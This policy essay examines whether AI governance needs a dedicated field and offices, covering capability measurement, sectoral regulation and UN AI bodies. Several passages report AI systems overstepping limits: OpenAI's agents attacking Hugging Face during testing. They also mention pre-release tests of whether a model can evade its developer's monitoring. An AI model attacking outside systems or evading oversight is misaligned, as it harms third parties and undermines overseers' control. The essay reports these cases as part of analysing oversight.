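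Mittelsteadt's main example is a task force on whether the government should give researchers access to computing power and data. Congress required its 12 leaders to be technical experts. Their 104-page report described in detail how to run such a service, but spent only two paragraphs on the problem the service was meant to solve, which was that the cost of computing may keep newcomers out of the market. Whether it does is a question for economists. Mittelsteadt believes it mostly does not, and that the task force therefore designed a solution to a problem that barely existed.

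The criticism of the report seems fair whatever the right answer is. But Mittelsteadt's own answer is doubtful, at least for advanced AI, because Ramzanali describes cloud companies using preferential access to computing power to block new competitors. The two policy analysts disagree about a basic fact of the AI market, and settling the disagreement would take people who understand both economics and how developers train models.

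Mittelsteadt also accepts that the shortage is real. He cites a survey in which 87 percent of federal leaders said their agencies had significant gaps in AI resources, and half of agencies said earlier AI programmes had failed for lack of expertise. He objects to a field made up only of computer scientists. The World Economic Forum's *We must bridge the gap between technology and policymaking*, a 2019 essay by someone who teaches cybersecurity policy at Harvard, offers health policy as an alternative. Some specialists in that field follow medical research without doing any, and some medical researchers work closely with governments.

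Pascal says that policymakers do not need deep technical knowledge of AI to regulate it. This is surely right for ministers and members of parliament, who also vote on aircraft safety without being able to read the flight software. They can do so because somebody on their staff or at the regulator understands the software, and the Boeing case shows what may happen when nobody does.

### Whether the knowledge lasts

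Easterbrook said in 1996 that what he knew about cyberspace would be out of date in five years, "if not five months." Knowledge of AI also dates quickly. In his 2017 primer, Calo reported that nothing in the research literature pointed towards modelling even the full intelligence of a lower mammal, and prominent researchers had told him the same when he asked. An official who learned about AI from that primer would have been badly prepared for AI agents that complete days of skilled work.

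METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, produces what may be the best-known measure of AI progress. Its researchers give AI systems tasks, mostly in software, and estimate how long each would take a skilled person. A system's "time horizon" is the length of the tasks it completes half of the time. The best systems reached about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

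With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks AI systems can do grows roughly tenfold every year. If the trend held, AI systems could do tasks about a hundred times longer at the end of a two-year master's degree in AI policy than at the start.

Kinniment and colleagues write in the full title of their article that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure." One reason is that measuring how long a 27-hour task takes a person means paying a skilled person to spend most of a working week on it, preferably several times over. For METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, the evaluators had measured human times for only 5 of their 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. For Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model, the upper end of the error range was 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times in the previous version. The measure was improving,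 but an inflation figure with such a range would be of little use to a central bank.

Tasks without a clear right answer are harder still. In November, METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These findings are informative, but producing them takes expert judgment, and experts may disagree in a way that automatic checks of computer code do not.

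AI researchers also lack a good unit for measuring capability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a higher test score usually indicates a better model but not how much better. Kuznets could report that American income fell by 53 percent because dollars add up. Nobody can say in the same sense that AI became 53 percent more capable this year, since a small gain on a test may reflect a huge practical advance or almost none. Time horizons partly avoid this problem because they are measured in hours, but they cover only the kinds of task on METR's list.

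Finally, much of the best evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access, and Newsroom America reports METR's conclusion that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That may well be a good reason, but universities cannot teach evidence that only a handful of outsiders may see, and other scientists cannot check it.

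Supporters of a separate AI policy field have two decent replies. First, officials can often manage with a ranking or a pass or fail result. To decide whether a model needs extra safeguards, it may be enough to know that it can break into a well-defended computer network without help, and its exact score above that level hardly matters. Second, methods last longer than facts about particular models. Epidemiologists learn how to investigate an outbreak, which remains useful when the virus is new. An AI official could similarly learn how to design a test, read an error range and notice when a company has chosen a flattering comparison.

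These replies are stronger on teaching than on measurement. A profession could form around testing methods, even though METR has had to add harder tasks as models master the old ones. But AI does not yet have an equivalent of quarterly national accounts, and lawmakers have sometimes written rules as if it did. Reuel and colleagues compared laws and policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with the state of research in 2024. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the largest models to test them for systemic risks with "standardised protocols", but no evaluation existed for many risks. Researchers have built many tests since then, but this premise still has the weakest support of the four.

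### New offices or existing ones

Brundage and Bryson wanted a commission to gather only part of the government's AI expertise, since many agencies deal with AI and all of them need experts. They also proposed an AI Extension Service, modelled on the US government's advisers for farmers, to help charities, small businesses and local governments use AI. The service would have given specialists a reason to join the government other than writing rules.

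Calo listed several options without choosing one. The government could create an advisory committee or a standalone commission, revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995, or let each branch hire its own technical staff. He also saw merit in the existing piecemeal approach because it responds to differences between fields and leaves room for experiments.

The main practical reason for starting afresh, given by Stix, is that building an institution for a purpose may be quicker and cheaper than persuading an old one to change its structure. But new institutions are hard to change once they exist, and in a crisis governments tend to use the ones they already have. This is a reason both to design an AI office carefully and to hesitate before creating one, because an office with the wrong task could be an obstacle for decades.

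Under sectoral regulation, each existing authority governs AI within its own field, which avoids this risk. A medicines regulator knows what a harmful dose is, and a financial regulator can already inspect a bank's records. They would apply the same standards to an AI system as to a person doing the same job. Governments have mostly dealt with electricity this way.

The most influential defence of this general outlook is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change society about as much as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and about as gradually. They think that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and that governments should therefore prefer policies that help under many different assumptions. They favour several regulators, ideally competing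 ones, over "one regulator in charge of everything."

Biological weapons are the clearest example of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning. Anyone who wants to make one needs materials and equipment, with or without a chatbot. Existing authorities can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which also protects against terrorists who don't use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that regulators can draw their categories too broadly. An insurer may use one AI system to reject claims and another to read scanned forms, and a rule that classified all AI in insurance as high-risk would treat both the same way. Someone who knows insurance is less likely to make that mistake.

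This essay gives opponents of an AI field only limited support, though. Its authors favor more technical expertise in government, whatever AI turns out to be. They admit that having many regulators could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if one came to exist. As the legal review journal Jotwell notes, they oppose aggressive safety legislation, such as the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. They do not object to laws on deepfakes, job losses or other present harms.

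Coordination is also a problem, as the same two authors acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Their approach needs legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate and somebody to warn hospitals and power companies quickly about new dangers. They doubt that the US federal government is good at any of this. A system of many regulators would lose much of its appeal if they didn't communicate, and the most natural remedy is an office to coordinate them.

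### An acne prescription and an unreleased model

Since 5 October 2026, Utah has allowed an AI system from the company Nolla Health to issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), the system may choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

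A health regulator can handle this with little knowledge of AI. The worst likely outcomes are irritated skin or a missed diagnosis, which doctors recognise and know how to treat. Supervision is loosened gradually, much as it is when hospitals train young doctors. Perhaps the only new problem is that the company could replace the underlying model overnight, and results from the first 500 patients would then be poor evidence about the new one. The regulator could require the company to report such changes and start the checks again.

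Even here, a dedicated office may have helped. Utah had earlier let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines, under an agreement made through the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Utah created the office in 2024 and lets it relax particular rules for a company during a trial. The office is small and the medical knowledge came from the medical field, but it gave companies somewhere to apply.

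Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose model and wants to release it next month. Before the release, somebody should find out whether the model can attack a power grid's software, help a novice grow a dangerous virus, or evade the company's own monitoring. A cybersecurity agency could test for the attack and a biosecurity agency for the virus, but testing whether a model can evade its developer is not traditionally anyone's job.

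Splitting the work would be awkward even where an agency is responsible for each part. The agencies would all need access to the same model, and the company would make one decision about releasing it. The health authority might want the model to refuse fewer questions, so that doctors get useful answers about infections, while the biosecurity agency might want it to refuse more. Someone would have to settle the disagreement before the release, and neither agency has authority over the other.

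Regulating AI systems only after their release may also be too late. Product regulators usually step in when a company sells something or a customer uses it, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, when the agents had no customers and so belonged to no sector.

Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that testing before release gains little time, because open models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the best closed ones by only a few months. In their view, governments should therefore focus on protecting hospitals, schools and power grids. But they also consider voluntary evaluation before release a fairly mild measure that could help defenders prepare if governments do it well. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks governments may have to keep some products off the market because AI's capabilities can surprise even its developers.

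The two sides disagree less about testing than about what to do after a bad result. One would warn the defenders, and the other might block the release. Either way, somebody has to run the test, and people who understand general-purpose models have to interpret it. That need is the best single argument for a dedicated office, but it only supports a fairly small one that tests models, not a ministry that also takes over areas such as medical prescribing.

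### What governments have set up

The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister of state for AI in 2017, and Canada appointed its first AI minister in May 2025. A ministerial title alone is weak evidence of expertise, and the same was true of environment ministries.

In the United States, President Biden ordered federal agencies in October 2023 to appoint chief AI officers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the White House budget office told agencies that April to keep the position. These officers mainly oversee how their own agencies use AI. They bring knowledge of AI into existing departments, which supporters of sectoral regulation would want, but they do not supervise the companies that build advanced AI.

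The institutes that test AI models fit the argument for a separate field more closely. Britain founded the first in November 2023 to evaluate advanced AI, research safety and share information. The United States, Japan and Canada soon followed. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

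Stix recounts that the European Parliament called for a European AI agency in 2017 and again in 2019. The EU instead set up an AI Office inside the European Commission, its executive. China has relied more on an existing authority. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, led work on the rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes that Reuel and colleagues examined.

| Body | Founded | Early official figure | Power over developers |
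|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, Britain | 2023 | £100 million in initial funding | Tests models with companies' agreement |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, United States | 2023 | Up to $10 million for 2024 | Tests models with companies' agreement |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024 | 50 million Canadian dollars over five years | Research and advice |
| AI Office, European Union | 2024 | 140 planned staff | Can demand information and, through the Commission, impose fines |

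These figures date from when governments announced or founded the bodies, so they reflect ambitions better than present size. They suggest that Britain took the need for technical staff more seriously than most. A larger budget does not always bring more authority. Britain's institute had the largest initial budget of the three national ones, but it depends on companies to give it access, while the AI Office can require them to.

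### AI against the four conditions

A governable discipline needs an agreed object, regular measurements, a profession and permanent offices that deal with the subject wherever it comes up.

People disagree about what counts as AI. Calo found that some counted spam filters while others reserved the word for much more complex systems, and a definition broad enough for both would cover much of modern software. Advanced AI is easier to define. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. This threshold is crude, and officials will have to move it as developers learn to do more with less computing power, but they can apply it. Economists, too, started measuring national income before they agreed on what belonged in it. Advanced AI therefore roughly meets the condition that a policy field have an agreed subject,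 but AI as a whole does not.

AI only partly meets the measurement condition. Evaluators publish results often, and their rankings of models are useful. But their error ranges are wide, they keep having to change the tasks, and no accepted figure compares countries' AI the way GDP compares their economies.

The profession is young and small. Reuel and colleagues mention fellowships such as TechCongress and Horizon, which place technical people in American policy jobs. Institutes also now hire researchers to test models. The profession still has no standard training, and its employers must compete with company salaries. A government can recruit a hundred good people through fellowships and direct hiring, as it could recruit economists in 1946, but it cannot yet count on a steady supply.

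Several countries have permanent AI offices, but few of these have authority over other ministries' fields. The EU comes closest because its AI Act sets common rules across sectors, though it leaves much of the enforcement to existing national authorities. Elsewhere, the testing institutes mostly advise. By this standard, AI as a whole is about as governable as the internet, since many offices are involved and each controls little. Advanced AI is a more promising candidate for a policy field of its own, because only a few companies build it and no older ministry has a strong claim to it.

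## A dedicated UN office for AI

Britain's AI Security Institute is a dedicated unit, meaning an office with permanent staff that works only on AI. The UN has no close equivalent. Its research centre in The Hague works on AI and robotics but belongs to an institute for crime and justice, and its Digital Office covers all digital technology.

A dedicated unit has permanent staff, whereas the members of an advisory group have other jobs and go back to them once they finish their report, as the members of the Advisory Body did in 2024. A conference lasts only a few days. Most dedicated units can only study, advise and persuade, though some, like the EU's AI Office, are regulators and can order companies to do things. The main advantage of permanent staff is that they remember earlier work, so someone who read last year's tests of a model can tell whether this year's are any better. Governments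 also know whom to call with a question.

### The centre in The Hague

The United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI) studies crime and trains the officials who deal with it. It dates its programme on AI and robotics to 2015, although it has also given the year as 2014. Its first events on AI were largely about weapons. In October 2015 it held an event at the General Assembly on AI and international security, and a month later it raised the subject at a conference of the states that have banned chemical weapons. It also ran a course for journalists.

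On 29 September 2016, UNICRI's director, Cindy Smith, told the Assembly that the institute was opening the UN's first centre for AI and robotics. The centre was meant to help policymakers understand the technology's risks and benefits well enough to start discussing solutions. Smith and the Dutch ambassador signed the agreement to host it in The Hague on 7 September 2017. UNICRI (2017) promised that the centre would monitor developments around the world and contribute to policy, and expected AI to matter for health, education, energy and the environment as well as for crime.

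Irakli Beridze, then a senior adviser at UNICRI and now the centre's head, made similar promises to a Dutch newspaper, according to IBTimes UK's *Robots and artificial intelligence could destabilise the world, warns UN research institute*. He wanted concrete projects and said, "We will not be a talking club." He did not want to campaign to ban any technology, or even to slow it down. Beridze warned of instability if societies adapted too slowly, and the article mentioned mass unemployment and autonomous weapons among the dangers the centre would look into.

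The Dutch foreign ministry and the city of The Hague paid for much of this. By the formal launch in July 2019, UNICRI (2019) was also thanking the quantum computing firm 1QBit for its support.

The centre has run concrete projects, as Beridze promised, but nearly all of them concern law enforcement. UNICRI's *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2026) describes the centre as looking at AI "from the perspective of crime prevention, criminal justice and the rule of law." Its staff train police to use AI in investigating the sexual abuse of children online, help police forces adopt AI responsibly, work on policies for facial recognition and study how terrorists might use AI. The centre's listed priorities do not include unemployment, health or energy.

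So the centre's aims narrowed, and an older, undated description suggests how. UNICRI's *Centre on Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* still mentions that automation could put many people out of work, but partly because this might lead to more crime. A crime institute can deal with unemployment much more easily as a cause of crime than as a problem for labour policy, since the police forces and justice ministries it works with have little use for advice on retraining workers.

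The change in the centre's work was smaller, since its early work was already mostly about security. UNICRI may also have left the general questions to others on purpose. ITU, the UN's telecommunication agency, started its AI summit in 2017, and Guterres later assembled the Advisory Body. The narrower centre may well be more useful, because a few specialists can help with a specific problem, such as helping a police force find missing children faster. But a government that puts a new subject inside an old mandate should expect the staff to work mainly on the parts that fit the mandate. The UN got some AI specialists for policing this way, but it still needed somebody to deal with AI in general.

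### From the Technology Envoy to the Digital Office

Guterres said in 2018 that he intended to appoint an envoy on technology, and the first one took office in 2021. The envoy had few staff and depended on donors. In November 2024 the office had nine staff and two vacant positions, according to *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024), a report by the UN committee that advises the General Assembly on budgets. Three of the nine were junior experts, whom governments usually sponsor. Donors had given 5.3 million dollars in just under four years. The EU gave the most, 1.8 million, followed by the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a private charity, with 1.5 million.

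In the Global Digital Compact, states asked Guterres to propose a permanent office that would take over the envoy's work. He proposed 16 posts on the UN's regular budget, of which ten were new and six were existing jobs that donors had been paying for. He asked for $2.7 million for 2025, rising to $3.4 million in 2026.

The budget advisers supported the six existing jobs and rejected all ten new ones. They wanted a phased approach, but first a proper list of the groups that already coordinated digital work in the UN, so that the new office would not duplicate them. CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established* reports that member states followed this advice. The Assembly approved the office on 24 December 2024, and it opened on 1 January 2025.

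The ten rejected posts included both of the proposed policy researchers and two of the three coordinators for digital work across the UN system, who would have been based in Geneva. That left one coordinator on the regular budget for dozens of organisations. Donors may have paid for more people since then, and the office now has staff in Valencia, Spain, as well as in New York and Geneva. But the Digital Office started out roughly as small as the envoy's office. The main difference was that its core staff no longer depended on donors.

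UN ODET's *Who we are*, the Digital Office's own account of its mandate, lists five tasks:

- advise the UN's leaders on trends in technology;
- represent the UN on digital issues to governments, companies and researchers;
- help organise policy discussions;
- improve coordination within the UN system;
- follow up the Global Digital Compact.

The Advisory Body had wanted an AI office with similar tasks. The office would report to the Secretary-General, advise him on AI, support the proposed panel, dialogue and other new institutions, and connect the agencies' work. The Advisory Body wanted it to be "light and agile", which suggests a small staff.

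The biggest difference is that the Digital Office also deals with quantum computing and "emerging technologies", a term for which the UN has no single definition. Member states had asked for a flexible mandate, which is sensible for an office that should still be useful in 20 years. The drawback is that nobody has decided how much of the staff's time should go to AI. The original six regular-budget posts include an administrative assistant. If half of that time went to AI, the UN's central AI office would amount to three people on the regular budget.

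Its work on AI has also grown. When the office opened, UN ODET's *A new UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2025) announced that a key focus would be following up the Compact, including its decisions on AI governance. The Panel and the Dialogue followed eight months later, and Guterres has to support them without a new budget. The Advisory Body got most of the tasks it wanted for an AI office, but the regular budget provides hardly any new staff to do them.

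### What the agencies do

Most of the UN's work on AI happens outside the Digital Office. Its staff have no authority over the specialised agencies, and Secretariat officials described their role to the budget advisers as "horizontal facilitation and not hierarchical oversight."

ITU has the most visible AI programme. Governments founded it in 1865, and its members are now 194 states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations. It mainly allocates radio frequencies and satellite orbits and develops technical standards. Its AI for Good summit is partly a policy conference and partly a trade fair, with a robotics competition and a film festival. In July 2026 the summit and a related forum on digital development drew over 12,000 people from 177 countries, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026).

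ITU's work on standards gets less attention but probably matters more. During the summit, ITU (2026) announced a group that will develop ways for people and AI agents to identify themselves and interact safely. If an agent orders a thousand printers from an online shop, for example, the shop needs to know whose agent it is and whether the owner authorised the purchase, and it would help if every company checked this the same way. ITU cannot force anyone to use its standards, but governments sometimes write standards into law, and companies often adopt them because their products have to work together.

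UNESCO deals with the ethics of AI. Its 2021 recommendation covers an AI system's whole life, from research and design to shutdown and dismantling. It advises against using AI for mass surveillance or for social scoring, in which a government rates citizens by their behaviour. The recommendation does not legally bind UNESCO's members.

Many other organisations work on AI or digital technology within their own fields. The International Labour Organization deals with jobs, the World Health Organization with digital health and the World Intellectual Property Organization with patents and copyright. Since 2020 an Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, led by ITU and UNESCO, has brought them together. More than 40 UN organisations belong to it.

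In May 2024 the group published a white paper on how the UN system could govern AI, prepared partly for the Advisory Body (United Nations, 2024). The group reviewed the agencies' existing rules, standards and institutions and recommended continuing with a "networked approach", in which each agency works on AI in its own field and coordinates with the others. It also recommended that the agencies present their tools to member states as a single toolbox and hire more AI experts.

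The agencies were hardly neutral in concluding that the existing institutions were a good basis, since they were advising a body that was considering new ones. Their stated need for more in-house experts is more credible, because it amounts to admitting that they did not have enough.

### The AI for Good Global Commission

In July 2026 ITU added another body, the AI for Good Global Commission. According to the commission's *About the Commission*, the commissioners meet once a year at the summit, examine questions about AI and issue "calls to action", which are short statements of shared priorities together with specific projects. This role is more modest than making rules, and more modest than the one described in Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026), which reported that the commission would bring executives and heads of state together "to forge global solutions for AI."

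The commission is therefore an advisory and advocacy group. ITU does not describe it as having any power over states or companies, and its members are not permanent staff. ITU provides the secretariat, according to the commission's *Strategic Overview*. The commission is modelled on a broadband commission that ITU and UNESCO have run for more than 15 years.

The co-chairs are Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who leads ITU, is vice-chair. The presidents of Estonia and Iceland are among the 44 founding members, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports.

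The commission's three subjects are access to AI in poorer countries, the use of AI against global problems, and trust, including how much intervention is needed to make companies develop AI responsibly. Salesforce sells AI agents to businesses, so Benioff has a commercial interest in how the commission answers that last question, but he also knows more about that business than most presidents do. A commission can use such knowledge if enough of its members have different interests. On 9 July, a day after the first meeting, more than 45 organisations and experts asked ITU for strong representation of civil society and academia. In their letter, published in ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026), they warned that people already see many discussions of digital governance as undemocratic. ITU says that more commissioners will join.

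### Overlap, and the defence of a distributed system

The commission first met in Geneva on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended there. ITU says the commission will complement the Dialogue and the Panel. But trust and unequal access were major subjects at both meetings, and it isn't clear what a yearly meeting of 44 prominent people can add to a yearly meeting of all member states, except perhaps money and publicity from companies.

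Overlap in the UN's digital work is much older than the commission. In 2021 a survey of more than 40 UN organisations produced over 500 submissions about their digital activities. A 2023 policy brief by Guterres found overlaps in some areas and gaps in others, such as data governance, and complained of "fragmented and irregular policy discussions." Even the work of coordination is spread over several groups. The budget advisers' report lists three that deal specifically with technology:

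| Group | Founded | Members | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Group on the Information Society | 2006 | 39 agencies | ITU, with three others in rotation |
| Task team on science, technology and innovation | 2015 | 47 UN entities | The UN's economic and social department and its trade body, UNCTAD |
| Inter-Agency Working Group on AI | 2020 | Open to all interested agencies | ITU and UNESCO |

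These groups have different tasks, and the figures do not measure how much work they duplicate. Two agencies that both train officials in AI may be training different people in different countries. So there is good evidence that the system is crowded, but less evidence of how much effort this wastes.

Following AI work across several UN bodies is probably hardest for small states. A large foreign ministry can send one diplomat to ITU, another to UNESCO and a third to the Dialogue. A small one may have a single person in Geneva to cover all of these as well as trade and human rights. Secretariat officials used this argument for the Digital Office, saying that smaller delegations could treat it as their "first port of call". They also argued that no existing organisation had a broad enough mandate to coordinate the rest.

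The case for a distributed system is much like the case for regulating by sector within a country. A central AI office would have to learn what the World Health Organization already knows about hospitals, or consult it, and a mistake by the office could affect every field at once. The Global Digital Compact also supports a distributed system and explicitly accepts that the UN's digital work is broad and decentralised.

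The white paper adds that AI systems are decentralised, unlike aviation, shipping and nuclear energy, which each have their own UN organisation. This is right about how people use AI, since hospitals, farms and schools use different systems for different purposes. The argument is much less convincing for advanced AI, because the white paper itself describes how companies in a handful of countries control most of the chips, cloud services and models. A network of agencies organised by use can also miss a risk that arises before anyone uses a model, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

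The agencies should therefore probably keep most of their AI work, while the Digital Office helps governments navigate it. One coordinator in Geneva is a small staff for that job. More staff would be worthwhile even if the UN never creates a unit to test advanced models.

### Cuts, unpaid dues and the next Secretary-General

The Digital Office is unlikely to get more staff for now because the UN is short of money. The UN originally proposed additional resources for the office in 2026. Guterres then revised the whole budget as part of UN80, a programme he launched in the UN's 80th year to cut costs and reorganise its work. IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations, reported that the revision would reduce spending by 15.1 percent and posts by 18.8 percent compared with 2025.

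The General Assembly cut the budget by less than Guterres proposed. According to Navarro (2026), in *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs*, it approved a regular budget of 3.45 billion dollars for 2026, about 7 percent less than the previous year's, and the UN abolished some 2,900 positions on 1 January. It is unclear how much of the planned increase for the Digital Office survived.

Smaller budgets do not help much if states fail to pay their share. Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) quotes the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, as saying in July that the United States, the largest contributor, would owe about 1.8 billion dollars by the end of 2026 if it made no further payments. He expected the regular budget to run out of money by September unless more came in.

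An old accounting rule made the shortage worse. Suppose the UN has a budget of 100 dollars but its members pay only 80, so it spends 80. Under the rule, it had to credit the other 20 dollars to its members, including those that had not paid, even though it had never received the money. The credits reduced what members owed later, so a shortage in one year caused another. On 30 June 2026 the Assembly agreed to a four-year trial in which the UN returns unspent money only when it has it. Without the change, the UN would have had to return 420 million dollars from the regular budget in January 2027.

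Guterres has proposed a further cut of 1.2 percent for 2027, with more relocations and abolished posts, as Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026) reports. The United States wants to go much further. In IANS's *US seeks $1 billion UN budget cut, 4,000 posts* (2026), a State Department spokesman described an effort to cut more than a billion dollars and said that the UN should be "doing less" and doing it better. The United States wants the UN to return to its core tasks, so it may not support a larger AI office.

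The cuts do not affect all the AI units equally. The Digital Office is exposed because its core posts moved in 2025 to the supposedly safer regular budget, which shrank a year later. The centre in The Hague has relied on the Netherlands and other donors, so its future depends more on them than on the Assembly. ITU and UNESCO have their own budgets, but the United States announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

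Guterres leaves on 31 December 2026 as well, and the UN has not found a successor. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council, where a candidate needs nine of 15 votes and no veto. Before the formal vote, Council members "encourage" or "discourage" each candidate in secret straw polls. The five permanent members use red ballots, so everyone can see whether a candidate faces a possible veto, but not from whom.

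The tenth straw poll, on 30 November, failed to produce a winner, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). These were the results for four of the candidates:

| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members among those discouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh, United Arab Emirates | 8 | 5 | 1 |
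| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett, Guyana | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi, Argentina | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan has enough votes but faces two possible vetoes. Nusseibeh is one vote short and faces one possible veto, down from three in the 20 November poll. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, a longtime UN observer, was fairly confident that there would be a deal before Christmas but now thinks a vacancy is becoming more likely each day. Officials have been considering an acting chief or an extension of Guterres's term, according to The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026).

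The delay matters for AI because the Digital Office reports to the Secretary-General, and Guterres started much of the UN's AI work himself. He created the envoy's post and assembled the Advisory Body, neither of which required a vote by member states. An acting chief could keep the Digital Office running but would probably struggle to start anything comparable, or to persuade member states to pay for the ten posts they turned down in 2024.

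## A scientific panel on AI

The Digital Office also has to support the Panel, whose 40 members will still be serving after Guterres leaves office. A scientific panel is a group of experts who establish what researchers know about a subject and what they still dispute, without telling anyone what to do about it. Its members read the existing research, judge how good it is and write down what they can agree on, so that governments with few AI specialists can work from the same facts as governments with many. They usually don't do experiments themselves.

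The UN describes the work of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI as "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, the panel's preliminary report (2026) found that government experts mostly receive the safety test results that AI developers choose to share. This finding is relevant to policy because ministers who rely on these results now know they may be incomplete. A prescriptive statement would be that governments should force developers to hand over their models for independent testing before release.

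That may be good advice, but it depends not only on the evidence but also on how much delay the public should accept in return for more safety, and on whether officials should see trade secrets. Computer scientists have no special authority on either question, and a government that dislikes their advice may start to dispute their findings as well. Experts can get closer to advice by making conditional statements, for example that a government will need access to the models if it wants to check developers' results itself. Such statements tell ministers what a goal requires and let them choose the goal.

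The Panel has not always kept to this. Its report includes the sentences "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems" and "The most urgent governance shift required is from content moderation to system architecture," both of which are advice, though they may well be right.

### Members, staff and money

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 places after an open call in September 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reported that ITU, UNESCO and the Digital Office reviewed the candidates. Guterres then sent the Assembly a single list of 40 names. The members' term runs until 11 February 2029, according to Minkara (2026), who works at the UN's information centre in Washington.

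No country may have more than two members. The United States, China and Germany each have two, and 34 other countries have one. Fifteen members come from Western states, a group that in UN elections includes the United States, Israel and Türkiye. Ten come from Asia and the Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean and three from Eastern Europe. The Panel has 19 women and 21 men.

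Nationality is a poor guide to where a member works. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large US technology company. Since the Panel lists only two Americans, at least two of the four must be listed under another nationality.

The members elect co-chairs from both developed and developing countries, as the Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution count* explains. In March 2026 they chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. All members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other outside source. They must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict.

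Amandeep Singh Gill, who heads the Digital Office, coordinates the secretariat. Nine officials from other parts of the UN, including ITU, UNESCO and the human rights office, acted as rapporteurs for the preliminary report. Three people at the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting, and they answer to the Panel for content and to the university for administrative matters. The UN does not review or approve the Panel's findings.

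Member states had wanted the Digital Office to have a smaller role. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's negotiations on AI and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He writes that UN bodies compete for mandates and donors, sometimes by lobbying governments against one another, and that states therefore preferred to draw on the agencies' joint working group on AI. The mixed secretariat looks like a compromise, though the Digital Office still coordinates it.

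The resolution gave the Panel no budget of its own. The secretariat thanks four donors and says the Panel could not have done its work without them. They are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology industry.

States can question the panel's members at the General Assembly up to twice a year, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. A United Nations (2026) transcript records an informal meeting of this kind on 19 June 2026.

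The restriction to non-military AI is hard to apply to general-purpose models. The Panel leaves out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. But a model that finds flaws in a hospital's software can also find them in an air defence system. The Panel may describe this ability and warn about criminals who use it, but it may not assess what an army would do with it. Its risk assessment of advanced AI therefore omits a large subject, probably the one governments most want to know about.

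### The vote on the members

In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the other 74 states abstained or did not vote. Euronews (2026) reported Guterres as saying the Panel would let all countries "engage on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity.

The American delegate, Lovelace, voted no, saying the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" if authoritarian governments might influence them and impose a "vision of controlled surveillance societies." The United States also objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members.

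The Panel has no authority, so the objection about authority looks weak. But Washington may reasonably worry about the Panel's influence because, as Haas argued about experts in general, people who define a problem can change what governments want. It is less clear that authoritarian governments could steer the text, since the two Chinese members and one Russian member would each have to persuade dozens of colleagues.

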